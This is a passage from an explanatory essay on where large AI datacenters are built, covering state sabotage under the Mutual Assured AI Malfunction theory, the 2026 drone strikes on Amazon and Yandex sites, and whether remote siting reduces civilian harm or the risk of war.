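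Companies can also build their datacenters abroad. Analysts quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) think Malaysia could benefit if large American cloud companies face restrictions at home. A moratorium in New Mexico could then put the same chips under a second government's authority and add the risks that Brookings describes. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill is meant to prevent this by also banning exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable safety laws.

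Supporters can reply that moving takes time, and that what matters is the total amount of computing power. Blocking a site reduces that total only if sites and power are scarcer than chips. Suppose chipmakers can supply enough chips for 25 gigawatts of datacenters this year. If companies have sites and power for 30 gigawatts, blocking 2 gigawatts doesn't reduce the total, because the chips go to the remaining sites. If they have sites and power for only 20 gigawatts, blocking 2 leaves the world with 18 until somebody builds a replacement. Electricity and permits are scarce in much of the United States, so the reply has some force there, and it gets stronger as more places refuse datacenters.

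The delay would probably be short, though. If better methods keep halving the need for computing power every eight months, they would make up for a 10% shortage in

8 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 1.2 months.

A company short of capacity could also choose what to cut. It might serve fewer customers and keep training its most advanced model at full speed.

A construction ban doesn't affect existing datacenters, including the largest ones. In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules, and permanently ban AI systems that surpass human intelligence. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), it would also direct the government to use export controls and international agreements to stop other countries from building such systems. This bill also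 has little chance in the current Congress, but it would apply to training runs at existing datacenters such as the one at New Carlisle.

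## Datacenters as military targets

A government that can't stop a rival's training run through law or a treaty might try to stop it by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to do this. They advise building large AI datacenters in remote areas so that an attack would not endanger a city. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. This is the most prominent proposal to use distance from people as an AI safety measure, although the distance would not protect people from the AI system itself.

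### Why a rival might attack

Hendrycks and colleagues are mainly concerned with superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it alone might invent weapons that could overcome even a nuclear-armed rival, and a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it produced superintelligence. If every government expects this, none has much reason to race ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

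They expect sabotage to escalate in steps. Distance from a city matters for only some of them.

| Step | Examples | Danger to people near the site |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, hacking their phones | None |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, corrupting a training run, making chips fail more often | None |
| Open cyberattacks | Disabling the cooling or a nearby power plant | A blackout, if the plant also supplies them |
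| Physical attacks | Striking the datacenter or its power plant | Explosions, fire and perhaps a blackout |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many datacenters, threatening other targets | Depends on the targets |

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, because a state could do enough damage by hacking or recruiting insiders. If they are right, building datacenters in remote areas is a precaution against an unlikely event.

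### How likely strikes are

Several critics doubt that states would behave as the theory predicts. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a missile launch is unmistakable, while AI improves gradually and partly in secret, so a rival may not know when to act. An attack could also bring retaliation. In 2018 the United States left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack, and a missile strike on American soil would be more provocative.

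The attack might not achieve much either, since the victim could rebuild or move its training elsewhere. Suppose a country's computing power doubles every year and a rival destroys all of it today, but chip factories and construction carry on as planned. After one year the country has 1 unit of computing power instead of 2, which puts it a year behind. After two years it has 3 units instead of 4, and the remaining delay is

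12 × log₂(4 ÷ 3) ≈ 5 months.

To buy more time, the attacker would have to strike repeatedly or destroy the chip factories too.

David Abecassis, another critic, argues that the threat of sabotage wouldn't deter a state determined to build superintelligence. He also thinks AI systems that improve themselves might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that most projections put this at months to years. They add that the threat would be useful even against a determined state, because protecting its datacenters would divert money and effort from research.

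Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts numbers on the main steps of the theory. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would sabotage American AI badly enough to delay it by six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is

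0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%.

His estimates also imply a chance of about 17% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which is the more dangerous outcome. These are one researcher's judgments. The estimates include cyberattacks as well as missile attacks, so the chance of a physical strike should be lower.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks. It concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else from gaining one. The country in the lead might therefore strike the one catching up, so a Chinese datacenter could be as much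 at risk as an American one.

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends that American officials use a scenario exercise to work out at what point, and by what means, they might act against a Chinese AGI project. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the CNAS report as suggesting military strikes, but the report's executive summary does not recommend them. A foreign government could misread the report in the same way.

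The risk also depends on what leaders believe about AI. Clark (2025) warns in *Import AI 430* that government advisers can prepare leaders by telling them how powerful AI may become, but that doing so could also give those leaders a reason to attack.

### Why not build underground

Hendrycks and colleagues think it is impractical to protect the largest datacenters by building them under mountains. Construction would take three to five times as long as usual, and the cost would rise to several hundred billion dollars. Adding ten times as many chips later would be prohibitively difficult. A rival could still hack the site, recruit its staff or sabotage it during construction.

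Heat is another obstacle. A site that uses 1 gigawatt of electricity has to release 1 gigawatt of heat, and its cooling equipment has to be at the surface or connected to it. An attacker who destroyed the cooling equipment or the power lines could stop the computers without reaching them.

Hendrycks and colleagues also consider fortifying datacenters unwise, because even a rumor of it could convince a rival that a state was seeking dominance. They compare fortification to missile defense, which the United States and the Soviet Union limited by treaty in 1972 so that each would stay vulnerable to the other. If a state fortified its datacenters and refused to negotiate, Hendrycks and Khoja would take that as confirmation of hostile intentions.

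Under this plan, the most advanced datacenters would be far from people but still open to attack. Delaney notes that supporters of the plan should also oppose raising security to SL5, so that rivals could watch a project and hack it instead of bombing it. This conflicts with protecting the model's weights from those rivals. SL3 might keep out terrorists and criminals but not states, and a state that could sabotage the model could probably also steal it.

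### The argument for city avoidance

Hendrycks and colleagues give city avoidance only a short paragraph, which appeals to the precedent of missile silos and command centers. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. A state might physically attack a large AI datacenter.
2. An attack would harm more people if the datacenter were in or near a city.
3. A remote datacenter could do the same work at an acceptable cost.
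4. Being remote would not increase the chance of an attack, or of a war following one, by enough to cancel the benefit.

The United States put most of its missile silos in thinly populated plains, but from the 1960s to the 1980s it also kept 54 Titan II missiles in silos around the cities of Tucson, Wichita and Little Rock.

A datacenter can run inference for distant users without being next to a city, which answers the objection to the third premise that inference needs to be near users. The planned UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi is supposed to offer low-latency service to almost half the world's population, according to 财联社's *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Some of those users would be thousands of kilometers away, and moving the site 100 kilometers into the desert would add only about 1 millisecond to a round trip.

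Companies are also choosing remote sites for commercial reasons. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* reports that 67% of new American datacenters are planned for rural areas, where energy is cheaper.

Sites that only serve customers might not need to move. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to open their datacenters to inspection so that rivals can leave ordinary AI services alone and worry only about dangerous projects. It could be difficult to judge from outside whether a site only serves customers, since Anthropic has used the same chips for inference by day and training by night.

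### Iran's strikes on Amazon

The first premise became much harder to deny in 2026. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February, Iran fired missiles and drones at American bases and civilian infrastructure around the Gulf. In March, drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) datacenters in the United Arab Emirates, and a third in Bahrain was damaged. In *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*, Balents (2026) calls this the first deliberate physical attack on private-sector datacenters in military history.

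The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems did further damage. Banks and payment platforms lost services. The Modern War Institute's account mentions no deaths or injuries at the datacenters, though that doesn't prove there were none.

Cloud providers protect customers against the loss of a building by dividing each region into availability zones, which are separate clusters of one or more datacenters. A customer can keep copies in several zones and continue operating if one fails. The zones are far enough apart that a fire or flood should hit only one, but a war can damage all of them. In *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*, Tangermann (2026) quotes Amazon's admission that damage from the strikes spanned several zones and exceeded what its services were designed to withstand.

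In September Amazon said it couldn't restore data that customers had kept only at two of the damaged sites. Most customers had restarted in other regions from backups or by copying data that was still accessible, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Keeping copies far apart helped these customers recover, whereas the datacenter's distance from the nearest town did not.

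Drones hit Amazon's Bahrain operations again in April, and another attack damaged an Oracle datacenter in Dubai. Iran also named 18 technology companies as legitimate targets. According to Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres*, Iran reasoned that the companies' facilities were civilian-owned but served as extensions of an enemy's power.

### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex

Within four days in October, Ukrainian drones hit three datacenters belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. Russia had spent the previous month attacking Ukrainian datacenters and telecom sites, and President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine was responding in kind.

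The first strike, on October 8, started a fire at Sasovo, a small town southeast of Moscow, and stopped all work at the datacenter there. The site held two of the three supercomputers that Yandex uses to develop its AI models. Yandex told cloud customers to switch to other zones, and its main consumer services kept running, according to Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*. But the websites of Russian Railways and several other companies had problems. A second strike the next day disabled several modules of a datacenter in the Kaluga region. No employees were injured at either site, according to UNN's *An attack by Ukrainian drones shut down two of Yandex's data centers*.

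The third datacenter, in the city of Vladimir, draws about 40 to 50 megawatts. Losing it affected far more people. Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia* reports that more than 80 services failed, including Yandex's voice assistant and the interface other companies use to access its AI models. The attack also damaged electrical substations and cut power to parts of the city. By Sunday morning, crews had restored heating, water, and about 80% of the electricity in the affected areas.

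Russia said its air defenses shot down 479 drones that night, which suggests that a fixed target is hard to protect from a large attack. All three sites were hundreds of kilometers from Ukraine. An article in War on the Rocks concludes from the fighting in Ukraine and the Gulf that distance alone cannot protect a datacenter.

A remote datacenter can still be at risk if it is near another target. The datacenter at Sasovo stands on the grounds of a machine-tool factory that supplies Russia's defense industry, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*. It may not have been the only target there.

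### Redesigning Stargate UAE

The UAE-US AI Campus faces the same problem. The original plan was a single 5-gigawatt campus covering 26 square kilometers. Its first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, is under construction near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been attacked. In April, Iran's armed forces threatened the project in a video that included a map of its supposed location.

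The UAE is now likely to spread the project over many sites, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Officials are also considering air defenses and underground buildings. The first phase is expected to continue with some changes. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is going as planned but it keeps the details under review.

NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears* lists other possible measures, including drone and missile interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete and extra power and cooling systems. Officials might put military data and other highly sensitive material inside mountains. This fits the view of Hendrycks and colleagues that it's practical to bury a small datacenter but not a giant one.

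Unlike city avoidance, which tries to make a strike less deadly, dispersal makes a strike less useful to the attacker. *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) recommends dispersal because an attacker then has to hit more places to do the same damage. If the UAE split 5 gigawatts evenly among ten sites, destroying one would remove only 10% of the capacity. But some of the ten sites might be closer to people than the original campus.

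### How a frontier AI site would differ

The 2026 strikes mostly hit ordinary cloud services. They show that states at war will attack datacenters, that a few drones can disable one for months, and that services survive if customers have copies elsewhere. They are weaker evidence about a strike meant to stop a rival's most advanced AI.

Iran's strikes were meant to hurt American companies and the countries that host American forces, while Ukraine's were retaliation in a war that had already lasted more than four years. Neither country was trying to prevent a rival from building superintelligence. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the Yandex strikes to have minimal effect on the global AI race, because Russia is far behind. There is no precedent yet for a nuclear-armed state bombing another's AI project in peacetime.

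The sites were also much smaller. The New Carlisle campus uses at least 20 times as much power as the Yandex site in Vladimir. A cloud provider can move thousands of small jobs to spare machines elsewhere, but a company training its most advanced model may have nowhere else with enough chips. It could keep the saved weights at another site, so a strike would probably delay training and destroy hardware without destroying the model.

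Replacing the hardware could be the slow part of recovering from a strike. Yandex's supercomputers use Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia can't easily buy because of sanctions, so a researcher cited in UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers disrupt services in Russia* expects recovery to be costly and difficult. An American company could order new chips, though it might have to wait if other customers had already bought the supply.

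### Who is hurt when a site is hit

Distance protects a datacenter's neighbors from an explosion, but the distance needed is short. A blast from 500 kilograms of high explosive destroys ordinary houses within roughly 45 meters and breaks windows several hundred meters away. These distances grow with the cube root of the explosive's mass, so eight times as much explosive only doubles them. A few kilometers of empty land would protect neighbors from the blast and from most drones that missed or fell after being shot down.

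Missile silos needed more space because the expected attack was nuclear. A 100-kiloton weapon is about 200,000 times as powerful as 500 kilograms of explosive, so it would destroy houses within roughly

45 m × ∛200,000 ≈ 2,600 m,

or somewhat farther if it exploded high above the ground. Explosions near the ground can also spread radioactive fallout over hundreds of kilometers. A datacenter contains nothing comparable that a conventional strike could release.

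Wherever a datacenter is, a strike on it most endangers the people inside. A finished datacenter needs few workers for its size, which may help explain why nobody was hurt at Sasovo or Kaluga. A strike on a campus under construction could hurt many more people, since thousands may be working there, as they were at Stargate's site in Texas.

An attack on a datacenter can also harm people far away who depend on it, such as patients whose hospital loses its records. Building the datacenter in a remote area doesn't protect these patients, but keeping backups in another region does.

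The damage in Vladimir is more direct evidence for keeping datacenters away from cities, because residents lost power and heating. It also shows that distance alone may not protect a city. As Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge, a state could attack the power plant instead of the datacenter. If a remote datacenter shared that plant with a city, the attack could black out the city. Delaney's advice addresses this better, because he suggests remote sites that are also separate from critical military and civilian infrastructure.

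### Whether siting changes the chance of war

A conventional strike on one datacenter might kill dozens or hundreds of people. It would become a catastrophe mainly by starting a wider war, so the fourth premise matters most.

Building a datacenter in a remote place could make a strike on it more tempting. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves make a similar argument against a proposed government superintelligence project in the American desert, which satellites could easily see and a rival could attack preemptively. Visibility is a weak reason to prefer a city, since a giant campus is easy to see anywhere. The stronger worry is that an attacker who would hesitate to kill thousands of civilians may be willing to destroy an isolated building.

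The laws of war also make remote datacenters easier to attack lawfully. According to an expert cited by UA.News, a datacenter is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military operations and destroying it gives a definite military advantage. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) argues that commercial datacenters supporting military AI may sometimes qualify. Even then, the attack must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and this limit is easier to meet at a remote site.

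But the same body of law supports keeping datacenters away from cities. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions asks states to avoid, as far as feasible, locating military objectives in or near densely populated areas. Keeping a likely target in a city because attackers might spare it there would use the residents as a shield.

On the other side, a strike that kills few people may be less likely to start a war, because the victim's government would be under less pressure to retaliate. Delaney gives this as a reason for remote sites. The two effects work against each other:

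expected deaths = chance of a strike × (deaths in the strike + chance it starts a war × deaths in the war).

Suppose a site near a city has a 1% chance of being attacked and a strike would kill 500 people. At a remote site the chance is 2%, because the attacker hesitates less, but a strike would kill only 20. Either strike has a 5% chance of starting a war that kills a million people. These numbers are invented, but they give

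- near the city: 0.01 × (500 + 0.05 × 1,000,000) = 505 expected deaths;
- at the remote site: 0.02 × (20 + 0.05 × 1,000,000) ≈ 1,000 expected deaths.

The remote site looks far better on deaths from the strike itself, with 0.4 expected instead of 5. But it looks twice as bad when deaths from a possible war are included. It would be the better site overall if a strike there had less than about a 2.5% chance of starting a war.

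Nobody knows the real values. Ukraine attacked Yandex sites in a small town and in a city of about 350,000 within a few days, so the presence of civilians doesn't seem to have protected the city site. But Russia and Ukraine were already at war, so the strikes are little evidence of whether civilians would deter an attack in peacetime or whether a strike on a remote site would stay limited.

Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor less than 20 kilometers from Baghdad is a closer precedent for a preventive strike. Israel said it attacked before the reactor started operating because a later strike could have spread radioactive material over the city. Concern for civilians seems to have led Israel to attack sooner. The raid killed 11 people. It didn't start a war between the two countries, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was already fighting Iran.

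Datacenter location probably affects the chance of war less than other factors do. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Moving a datacenter away from a city would do little to reduce such fears, though inspections might help.

The country a datacenter is in also matters. Iran struck American companies' datacenters in the Gulf, which its drones could easily reach, rather than in the United States. The Modern War Institute thinks that building at home protects American and Chinese datacenters from all but the most aggressive attacks. It also warns that new AI hubs in southern Taiwan, away from crowded Taipei, could give China another reason to seize that part of the island. An American company that builds in an Ohio suburb instead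 of a Gulf desert puts its datacenter near more people, but a foreign government would risk much more by attacking it.
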